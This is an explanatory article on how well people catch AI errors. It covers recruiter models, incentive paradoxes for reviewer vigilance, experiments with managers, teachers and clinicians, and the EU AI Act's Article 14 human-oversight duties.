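A candidate is either good or weak. The AI produces a signal s between 0 and 1, which tends to be high for good candidates and low for weak ones. Its probability density is a·s^(a−1) for a good candidate and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for a weak one, where a is the AI's precision. At a = 1 the signal carries no information, and as a grows it becomes perfect. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with signal s is good is

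s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)].

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one 0, and that examining an application takes effort worth 0.2 and always leads to the correct decision. Examining it is then worth 0.8. The expected value of following the AI equals the probability that the AI is right, so the recruiter examines the application only if that probability is below 0.8.

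When a = 2, the AI alone is 75% accurate and the formula reduces to s, so the recruiter follows any signal below 0.2 or above 0.8 and examines the rest. A good candidate receives a signal below 0.2 with probability 0.2² = 4%, and a weak candidate receives one above 0.8 equally often, so the final error rate is 4%. The AI alone would get 25% of applications wrong, so the recruiter catches 21 of every 25 errors, or 84%. The same steps give the results for a = 1.5 and a = 3.

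| AI's accuracy alone | Applications the recruiter examines | Final error rate | AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 1.4% | 96% |
| 75% | 60% | 4.0% | 84% |
| 87.5% | 26% | 3.7% | 70% |

As the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, it makes fewer mistakes, but the recruiter leaves so many more applications unchecked that more mistakes get through. Above about 80%, the AI's improvement outweighs the effect of the recruiter's reduced effort, and final errors fall again. The share of the AI's mistakes that the recruiter catches falls throughout. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people reduce their effort when an AI's prediction is confident, which supports the basic mechanism.

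In the model, how much the weaker of Dell'Acqua's two AIs reduces errors relative to the stronger one depends on the effort cost. At an effort cost of 0.1, the weaker AI is clearly better, with an error rate of 1.0% for the 75% accurate AI and 1.6% for the 85% accurate one. At 0.2, the rates are almost the same, at 4.0% and 4.1%.

The assumption that effort always succeeds matters more. If examining a case leads to the correct decision only 90% of the time, it is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the recruiter follows the AI whenever it is at least 70% likely to be right. The final error rates for the same three AIs, from least to most accurate, become about 13.3%, 13.0% and 7.8%, so the most accurate AI now leads to the best decisions. The catch rates still fall, from about 74% to 58% to 45%. Better AI therefore reduces error catching under both assumptions, but it raises final errors only if people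 are nearly perfect when they try. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were right only 72% of the time without AI, so the assumption of perfect effort describes them poorly.

The model also leaves out any benefit to a company from the effort its staff save. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models people who can spend saved effort on additional projects. Better AI then always improves their combined output if they judge its ability correctly. Output can fall only when they overrate the AI and withdraw too much effort. Dell'Acqua's model fits this conclusion once the cost of effort is included. In the version with perfect effort, the combined cost of errors and examination falls from about 0.19 per application with the 65% accurate AI to 0.16 with the 75% one and 0.09 with the 87.5% one.

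### Objections and attempts to find the same effect

Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, pointed out that besides stating each AI's accuracy, the instructions described the stronger one as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some mistakes". Recruiters may have responded to this wording and ignored the percentages. The eight practice applications would have shown them little difference, because an 85% accurate AI makes about one mistake in eight and a 75% accurate one makes two. Collins suggested testing the stronger AI with the weaker one's description. If recruiters then stayed alert, the employer could keep the better AI and change only how it is described.

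Collins also observed that the stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time by itself, about ten percentage points more than the recruiters using it. On that measure, the recruiters were overriding it too often. He concluded that organisations should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. However, Dell'Acqua notes that applicants use websites to tailor their CVs to screening software. A recruiter may recognise these CVs, which would be a reason to keep a person involved, but the experiment did not test this.

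Popular accounts have overstated the finding. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. Dell'Acqua's estimates show that the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better.

The recruiters worked for only an hour, so the study cannot show how they would behave after months with the same AI. They might become bored and check less, or learn where it fails. The extra time recruiters spent with the weaker AI was already falling, from 12.5 seconds per application in the first half of the scored work to 7.8 seconds in the second. The weaker AI's advantage over no AI barely changed, from 3.3 to 3.1 percentage points. This gives little support to the paper's claim that recruiters learned to work with the weaker AI and improved.

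The study also remains a working paper. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, the HBS AI Institute's later look back at its research, still cites the 2022 version. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. Collins expected the accuracy result not to replicate but was more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

The most similar larger experiment found a different result. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 language models. On analysis and writing tasks, experts graded the models' own answers half a point higher, on a seven-point scale, for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The best models scored above 6. People scored about 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they used, because they improved weak models' drafts and made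 strong models' drafts worse. Better models therefore neither harmed nor improved the final work. The grades measured quality, not how many of the AI's errors people corrected.

An earlier experiment found that quality did rise with better AI, so the effect evidently depends on the kind of task. Merali (2024), in a paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested 300 professional translators, whose grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power.

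Other evidence from hiring suggests that people seldom correct an AI's errors when they all run in one direction. In an experiment described in *BiasLab* (2026), people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. Dell'Acqua's experiment was designed so that the AI's mistakes had no such pattern, and they may have been easier to resist.

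### Why vigilance costs more as errors become rarer

Dell'Acqua suggested that stronger incentives might keep people attentive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argued in 2025 that these incentives become more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. A company cannot see how carefully someone reviews an AI's work, so it has to pay for results. If the AI is usually right, a person who checks nothing gets almost the same results as one who checks everything.

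Suppose a worker must earn an average of at least $2 per item for inspection to be worth the effort, and inspection always reveals an error if there is one. If the AI is wrong on 10% of items, the reward per error found must be at least $20, because 10% × $20 = $2. If the AI is wrong on 1% of items, the reward must be at least $200.

The company in this example still pays $2 per item on average, because it pays the larger reward less often. But it must be able to tell which corrections were genuine, and the worker must accept long periods without a reward. If the company instead pays for each correct final result, it also pays for the items the AI got right. Inspection still raises the chance of a correct result by only one percentage point, so the worker needs $200 for every correct item. The company would refuse to pay this even if each error cost it $1,000, because preventing a 1% chance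 of that loss is worth only $10. It would therefore go without the inspection, even though the inspection is worth making at its true cost of $2.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated schemes, such as a bonus for an accurate batch, can slow the growth, but the payment still rises without limit as p approaches zero. Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because most checked items would have been correct anyway. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, reached a related result for investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay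 more to prevent shirking.

These models describe workers who weigh pay against effort. They leave out other motives, such as feeling responsible for errors, which might keep workers doing some checking without extra pay.

Rare errors can also be harder to notice, even when people are trying to catch them. In an experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers missed about 51% of targets when only 10% of items were targets, and a smaller share when targets were more common. Pooling several labellers' judgements reduced most kinds of error but did not reliably reduce these misses, because the labellers all tended to miss rare targets. A company that pays for more vigilance may therefore get less improvement than the incentive models predict.

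### Testing the remedies

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, a company facing this paradox may sensibly limit its use of AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. But a less reliable AI gives people more errors to catch. Out of 1,000 items, an AI that is wrong 1% of the time makes 10 errors, and one that is wrong 10% of the time makes 100. A person reviewing the weaker AI's work has to catch more than 90 of those 100 errors, and introduce almost none, to do better than the stronger AI working alone. Dell'Acqua's recruiters may have caught that large a share of the weaker AI's errors, but they overturned so many correct recommendations that a quarter of their decisions were wrong.

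Deliberately weakening an AI therefore makes sense only where people are very accurate when they look, or where the stronger AI's rare errors are far more harmful. Dell'Acqua proposes designing AI to keep people engaged, rather than simply making it worse. Alex Moehring, who co-wrote *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, makes a better case for a slightly weaker AI in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. An AI that learns from information the person does not already have avoids double counting without having to make extra mistakes.

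If a better screen reduces the cost of a reviewer's effort from $2 to 50 cents per inspection, the reward needed per error found falls from $200 to $50 at a 1% error rate. Predictable errors also lower the reward needed. If all the errors fall in a tenth of the items and the reviewer can recognise that tenth in advance, the error rate there is 10% and a reward of $20 is enough, even at $2 per inspection. Targeting inspections this way works less well when the AI fails on items that look ordinary. Cachon regards knowing when to trust the AI as a separate skill from reviewing its output or repairing it.

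Companies could also pay people for working independently. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person accepts an AI's advice when its chance of being right is at least

P_H − λ/(γ + β),

where P_H is the person's own chance of being right, λ is the cost of effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. For example, if a correct answer earns six pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort feels worth a penny, the threshold drops by one sixth. Someone who would be right 75% of the time then accepts advice that is only 58% likely to be right.

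One experiment tested two bonuses on 180 people who classified distorted photographs with an AI's help. A flat bonus for solving any image independently cut the share of images on which people accepted the AI's answer from about 51% to 13%. But accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%, because many people chose to "solve" the image and then entered the AI's answer anyway to collect the bonus. They did this on about 45% of images, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus.

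A targeted bonus, available only when the AI's confidence was low, raised overall accuracy to 65.3%. On images where people tended to outperform the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. Participants reported a higher mental load and completed fewer images. The paper reports the accuracy differences as statistically significant after weighting the data, but the overall differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is ordinarily too small to distinguish from chance with groups of 60 people. The changes in behaviour, including the gaming of the flat bonus, are much larger and more convincing.

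Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The company makes the AI give a wrong output on a small, random share of items whose correct answers the company already knows, and pays a bonus for each error corrected. The incentive then depends on how many errors the company plants rather than how often the AI fails. In the two-dollar example, planting errors in 10% of items makes a $20 bonus sufficient even if the AI is otherwise almost perfect, at an average cost of $2 per item. Planting also makes errors more common, which should help people notice them if the labelling results carry over.

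Planting errors seems the most promising remedy for work in which errors are rare, but the guarantee comes from a mathematical proof that assumes workers cannot tell planted errors from ordinary items. If they can, they will save their effort for the planted ones. The company must also remove any planted error a reviewer misses before it reaches a customer. It can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, so the consultancy that had forgotten to update its invoice rules would not have planted an invoice that broke the new policy.

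## Managers and teachers told that an AI did the work

By planting errors, researchers can also keep the quality of the work constant and change only what reviewers believe about its source. Two experiments published in 2026 did this with experienced professionals, using a replacement-style design to test whether people correct less when they think an AI produced the work.

### An "AI employee" on the organisation chart

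Some companies give their AI agents names, job descriptions and performance reviews. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, most of them in the United States. About 23% said their employer lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. The researchers, from Boston University and Boston Consulting Group's research institute, then ran an experiment to test whether this status affects how carefully managers check an AI's work.

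Of these managers, 857 took part in the experiment, and the researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Everyone in a field received the same documents, but the introduction gave one of three accounts of who drafted them. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft them. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that reported to them and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The rest read the same about Alex, a human employee.

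These accounts differ in more than the job title. The manager had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might sensibly check the newer one more closely, whatever its title. Alex had also been on the team for six months, so this difference doesn't affect the comparison between the two employees.

### The F1 score

Wiles and colleagues scored each manager's review with F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the planted errors that the manager flagged, so it corresponds to the catch rate. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. The formula is

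F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of which are real errors. Recall is 8/20, or 40%, precision is 8/12, or 67%, and F1 is 0.50. A manager who flags only one obvious error has perfect precision but a recall of 5%, which gives an F1 of about 0.10. Flagging every line would give perfect recall but poor precision. A high F1 therefore requires finding many errors without raising many false alarms.

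F1 can fall because people missed more errors or because they flagged more things that were not errors, so a 16% fall does not mean that they caught 16% fewer errors. The researchers gave no score to managers who flagged nothing or did not submit their documents. About 12% of the sample has no score, and this group may include some of the least careful reviewers.

### No average effect, but a difference in one subgroup

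Across all managers, what they were told about who wrote the drafts made no significant difference to any main outcome. Managers in the "AI tool" group had an average F1 of 0.48, and the "AI employee" label changed this by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. The margin of error was about four points either way, so a large average effect is unlikely. Even managers who believed they had used the tool themselves caught only about 41% of the planted errors.

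The results differ for managers whose employers already list AI agents on their organisation charts. The table's figures for the two employee labels are the tool group's average plus the researchers' estimated difference.

| Managers whose organisations list AI agents | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Planted errors caught (recall) | 37% | 30% | 42% |
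| Flags that marked real errors (precision) | 70% | 62% | 72% |
| Asked for a second review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% | about 0% |

The "AI employee" label lowered F1 by about seven points, or 16%, compared with the tool label. Managers caught fewer errors (lower recall), and a larger share of their flags were wrong (lower precision). This looks more like careless reading than reluctance to criticise ALEX-3, because reluctant managers would have flagged only the clearest errors, which should have raised precision. However, the evidence on precision is weaker than the evidence on recall.

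Almost everyone asked for a second reviewer when they had nothing to lose, so the researchers also tested a version in which managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. The "AI employee" label raised requests by 22 percentage points. Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, called this "passing the buck" in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). But most managers caught fewer than half the errors, so asking was usually the right choice. Managers' decisions to ask also matched their actual performance more often under the "AI employee" label.

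The extra requests could make up for the weaker checking. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the errors that remain, and managers ask for help regardless of how many errors they missed. With the tool label, the manager catches 37% of the errors and half the work gets a second review, so together they catch about 49%. With the "AI employee" label, the manager catches 30% and 72% of the work gets a second review, which again totals about 49%. About the same number of errors would get through, but the company would need many more second reviews. The calculation is optimistic, because a second reviewer who also thinks of ALEX-3 as a colleague may check less, and the two reviewers may miss the same errors.

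### How much weight the subgroup result can bear

When an experiment finds no overall effect, researchers who divide the sample in enough ways will usually find an effect somewhere by chance. Several things count in favour of this subgroup effect. Managers reported whether their organisation lists AI agents before they read who had drafted the documents. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the groups within the subgroup should be broadly comparable. Wiles and colleagues also had a reason to expect the difference, because ALEX-3 may seem like a real employee only to people whose company has something similar. The drop in error catching, the extra requests and the shift in responsibility are also consistent with one another.

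The subgroup is small, though. If it includes 23% of the 813 managers, it has about 190 people, or a little over 60 per label. The label's effect on F1 was 8.4 points worse in this subgroup than among other managers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 16 points. The difference in requests for review is better supported (p ≈ 0.004), but the difference in how much responsibility managers took themselves is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

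The researchers also tested whether the label's effect varied with daily AI use, working in the technology industry or company size, and found no similar pattern. This counts against some alternative explanations, but it also means they divided the sample in at least four ways and tested four main outcomes each time. Among 16 such comparisons, about one would look significant by chance. The team registered the experiment in advance, but the public entry, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), does not mention this subgroup, and the full analysis plan is not public. The entry dates the experiment to January 2026, but the draft paper says January 2025.

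Even if the effect is real, the experiment cannot show that adding an AI agent to an organisation chart makes managers check less, because it did not add one to anyone's chart. Organisations that list agents are larger and more often in technology, and their respondents held more junior positions, so something other than the listing may make the label matter there. The result gives companies good reason to test their own reviewers before giving an AI a job title, but it is too early to expect a loss of 16%.

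### Why press accounts say 18%

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of the researchers' article in Harvard Business Review, states that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. It cites a study of more than 1,200 managers, which is the size of the whole survey, but does not mention that the effect applies to a much smaller subgroup.

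The 16% figure describes F1. In the March 2026 draft, recall (the share of errors caught) in the subgroup fell by 7.1 percentage points from 37%, a relative drop of about 19%. The 18% figure therefore probably describes the number of errors caught and comes from a slightly different version of the analysis.

Rogelberg's article in Fortune also presents the effect as general. It reports that people assigned an AI employee were more worried about losing their jobs, but the draft found no effect of the label on job insecurity. In the survey, managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee were more worried, but that is a correlation. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* and *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, both make clear that the label made little difference to most managers.

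The study still appears to be a working paper. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the researchers issued a version in July 2026 with the new subtitle "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight". In that version, the reduction in error catching is still about 16% among the same subgroup.

### Teachers who revised a wrong grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested a similar question on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, with an incorrect grade of 5 out of 10 from either a colleague or an AI grading system. A list beside the exercise showed whether each of the five answers was correct, so teachers could work out the right grade by counting the correct answers.

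The researchers also varied the direction of the error. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the student deserved 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the student deserved 2. Teachers then entered the grade they thought fair. The main outcome was the distance between that grade and the correct one, which was 3 if a teacher left the 5 unchanged and 0 if they corrected it fully.

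| Average distance from the correct grade | Colleague's grade | AI's grade | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh error (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient error (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected harsh grades less when they believed an AI had given them. They closed a little over half of the three-point error when it was attributed to a colleague and a little under half when it was attributed to an AI. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 of a grade point, or about 14%. Adjusting for subject, county and the teachers' characteristics raises the difference to 0.30, which is divided by 1.38 to give the reported effect of 22%.

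The label made no significant difference for lenient grades. However, the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, so this result alone does not show that teachers treat lenient AI grades differently from harsh ones. A separate test that combined the harsh and lenient versions did find a significant difference between them. Under both labels, teachers corrected only about 36 to 40% of the error in lenient grades, a smaller share than for harsh grades, so their checking of lenient grades was no better.

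Some secondary accounts do not distinguish between harsh and lenient grades. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* opens by saying that people are less likely to correct mistakes if they believe an AI made them, but the experiment supports this only for harsh grades. The experiment measured how far teachers moved the grade, not how many teachers corrected it, so it does not report a catch rate. Every grade they saw was wrong, so it also cannot show how often they would have overridden a correct one.

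The effect was significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou called it "counterintuitive and concerning" that the teachers likely to adopt AI early deferred to it most. The paper's conclusion is more cautious because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap.

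Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers treat strictness as a sign of competence. After grading, teachers rated the original grader's ability, responsibility, fairness, intent and reasoning. In a statistical analysis of the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap because teachers who rated the grader highly on one quality tended to do so on the others. The competence explanation requires teachers to have rated the AI's ability above the colleague's, but the paper also reports that they rated the AI lower in both versions. Teachers may also have chosen their ratings to justify a grade they had already given.

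The task took about seven minutes, involved one exercise and had no consequences for a student. The list of correct answers made the error much easier to find than usual. The experiment therefore mostly measured people's willingness to overrule a grade they could see was wrong, whereas Wiles and colleagues also tested whether managers could find the errors.

### How responsibility affects checking

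Both experiments link weaker checking to a belief that the AI is responsible for its own work. Wiles told HCAMag that people blame themselves for a mistake they make in a spreadsheet, but might blame Steve if the company gave the spreadsheet that name. In the subgroup, managers took the most responsibility for Alex's work and the least for ALEX-3's, and their review scores followed the same order. But neither experiment directly changed people's sense of responsibility, so feeling less responsible may have been a result of poor checking instead of its cause.

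In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied accountability directly. Students flew the same kind of simulation as in the team's 1999 experiment, and the researchers made some of them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students noticed more of the events the automated aid had missed and followed less of its wrong advice. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not have the same benefit.

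This result matters for reviewers because training about automation bias had reduced only the errors people make by following wrong advice. People who expect to be held accountable for overall accuracy have a reason to look for problems even when the machine raises no alarm. Judging accounts clerks by how many invoices they clear each hour does not give them that reason.

Accountability imposed from outside does not always work. In the 1998 simulator study, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. Professionals may already feel accountable for their work, so telling them that they are would add little. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation. Conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more.

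In a 1999 review of accountability research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought only under certain conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it. Their audience should be well informed and care about how they reached the decision, not only whether it turned out well. They should also not know which answer the audience prefers, because people who know tend to give that answer. A clerk whose manager clearly wants invoices paid quickly may therefore become less critical when the manager asks for reasons.

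The distinction between process and outcome matters especially when an AI is usually right, because even a clerk who checks nothing will then have good outcomes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that workers judged on outcomes may rationally check AI output less. The models of incentives for vigilance show that paying more for good outcomes becomes expensive as errors get rarer. An employer could instead ask clerks to explain how they checked a few randomly chosen invoices, including whether they opened the supplier's record.

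Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies name a person who is accountable for each agent's work, set minimum standards for review, and ensure that reviewers still check the work themselves when they request a second review. The flight experiment gives some support to the first recommendation, but the team did not test any of the three. Naming a person helps only if that person has the time, information and authority to correct the work. Otherwise they take the blame for errors they could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the impact of a failure like a car's crumple zone.

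### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions a legal duty. Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out.

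The people who oversee the system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

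High-risk uses include screening job applicants and evaluating students' work, so an AI that grades exercises, as in the Greek experiment, would normally count as high-risk, while one that drafts a company's budget generally would not. The Act exempts some systems that only check work a person has already completed, and gives the example of software that looks for grades outside a teacher's usual pattern. The law therefore tends to impose fewer duties when a person decides first and the AI checks afterwards, although a system that profiles individuals remains high-risk.

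Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed this to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the date for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### Green's objection and the reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argued that such policies can do harm. Green compared the oversight required by 41 policies with the evidence on what people can do. People often fail to recognise bad advice and override good advice for poor reasons. Telling them about automation bias or giving them explanations does not reliably fix this.

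Green argues that requiring people to oversee a system has two harmful effects if they cannot do so. First, it makes a flawed or controversial system seem safe enough to use, because a person appears to be in control. A government that could not have defended an automated decision may adopt the same system once an official has to sign each result. Second, the requirement moves responsibility from the agency that bought the system and the company that built it to the employee who approved its output.

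Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

One reply is that Article 14 already obliges providers to make effective oversight possible, so a system that nobody can oversee effectively does not comply, even if its provider adds an approval button. On this reading, the law restricts the systems that worry Green. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts the evidence that overseers are unreliable but argues for institutions that do not assume they are reliable, for example by requiring them to give reasons and letting others review their decisions. The flight experiment gives this reply some support, because people got better at catching errors when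 the researchers changed what they were accountable for.

The reply depends on someone checking whether oversight is effective. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not explicitly require providers to measure the rate. For most listed uses, including hiring and grading, providers assess their own compliance. A provider could document a clear screen, a training course and a stop button without knowing how many errors a typical reviewer catches. Better conditions may also not be enough for a particular use. Even under the most favourable label, managers in the subgroup caught only about 42% of the planted errors.

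Green's objection is therefore strongest against oversight that nobody has measured. Before adopting an AI grading system, an education authority could answer much of the objection by giving teachers a mix of correct and incorrect AI grades, then counting how many wrong grades they correct and how many correct ones they change. The test would have to include grades that are too high as well as too low, and exercises without an answer key.

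## Clinicians who decide before they see the AI's view

The Greek teachers saw a grade of 5 before they had worked out their own. An organisation can reverse that order by having people record a judgement before they see the AI's answer. Researchers have tested this procedure on laypeople, physicians in laboratories and health workers in clinics.

### Why the order should matter

People who see an AI's answer first tend to anchor on it and adjust their thinking too little afterward. They may look for signs that it is right and never form the view they would have reached alone. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

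Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation should keep a person's opinion independent and make disagreement visible. A clerk who has already written "hold" has a conflict to resolve when the AI recommends "pay". The procedure may also reduce errors of omission, since the clerk has to search the whole invoice before the AI can direct attention to part of it. Employers can use the recorded judgements to measure how accurate people are without the AI and how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing its recommendation.

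When people decide before seeing the AI's view, they do the whole task on every item, so the organisation saves less time. If the person and the AI then disagree, the disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one.

### Cognitive forcing in a nutrition task

Deciding first is one form of cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for checklists, diagnostic time-outs and other procedures that interrupt quick judgement at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea into research on AI advice. They analysed the choices of 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time and otherwise suggested replacing a different ingredient in the meal.

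Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. A comparison group had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
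| Correct ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%. But people without AI picked the right ingredient on 49% of the same meals, so the AI's wrong suggestions still made people much less accurate.

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people in the forcing groups caught more of the AI's errors but accepted fewer of its correct suggestions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the scored meals, so the averages imply that people in these groups were right on about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion immediately.

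The experiment supports making people think before they accept advice. It does not show that deciding first works better than a delay, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

Buçinca and colleagues reported that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though the average differences were modest. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants who trusted and liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong. An employer who lets staff choose the design they like best may end up with one that leads them to catch fewer errors.

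Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. On meals the AI got wrong, their share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to about 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking just the ingredient.

### Physicians and an accurate AI

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, and varied when they saw the AI's analysis. One group saw it before giving their own. The other group decided first, using only conventional resources, and then consulted the AI. Both groups could then read a summary of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed.

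Physicians who decided first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 85%. The three-point difference could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87%. When an AI is this accurate, sticking with a first answer is more likely to lower a physician's score than to raise it.

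Deciding first also unexpectedly influenced the AI's analysis, which tended to match the answers that physicians in that group entered along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the decide-first cases and 3% of the others. The procedure protected the physicians' independence but made the AI's analysis less independent of their answers. Software can avoid this by having the AI complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

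The experiment measured the quality of diagnoses but not how many of the AI's errors physicians caught. A test of error catching needs an AI that is wrong more often.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports such a test. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but they chose its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

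Half the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

Final accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Deciding first did not help, and in the last block participants who did so were right 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was wrong about every sound in that block, so these percentages are also the rates at which participants caught its errors.

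Among participants who decided first, initial answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. But when the AI was 60% accurate or worse, their final answers were less accurate than their initial ones. Participants could see on the screen when the AI disagreed with them, and they often sided with it.

This may be because participants became less sure of their own initial answers before their trust in the AI fell significantly. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

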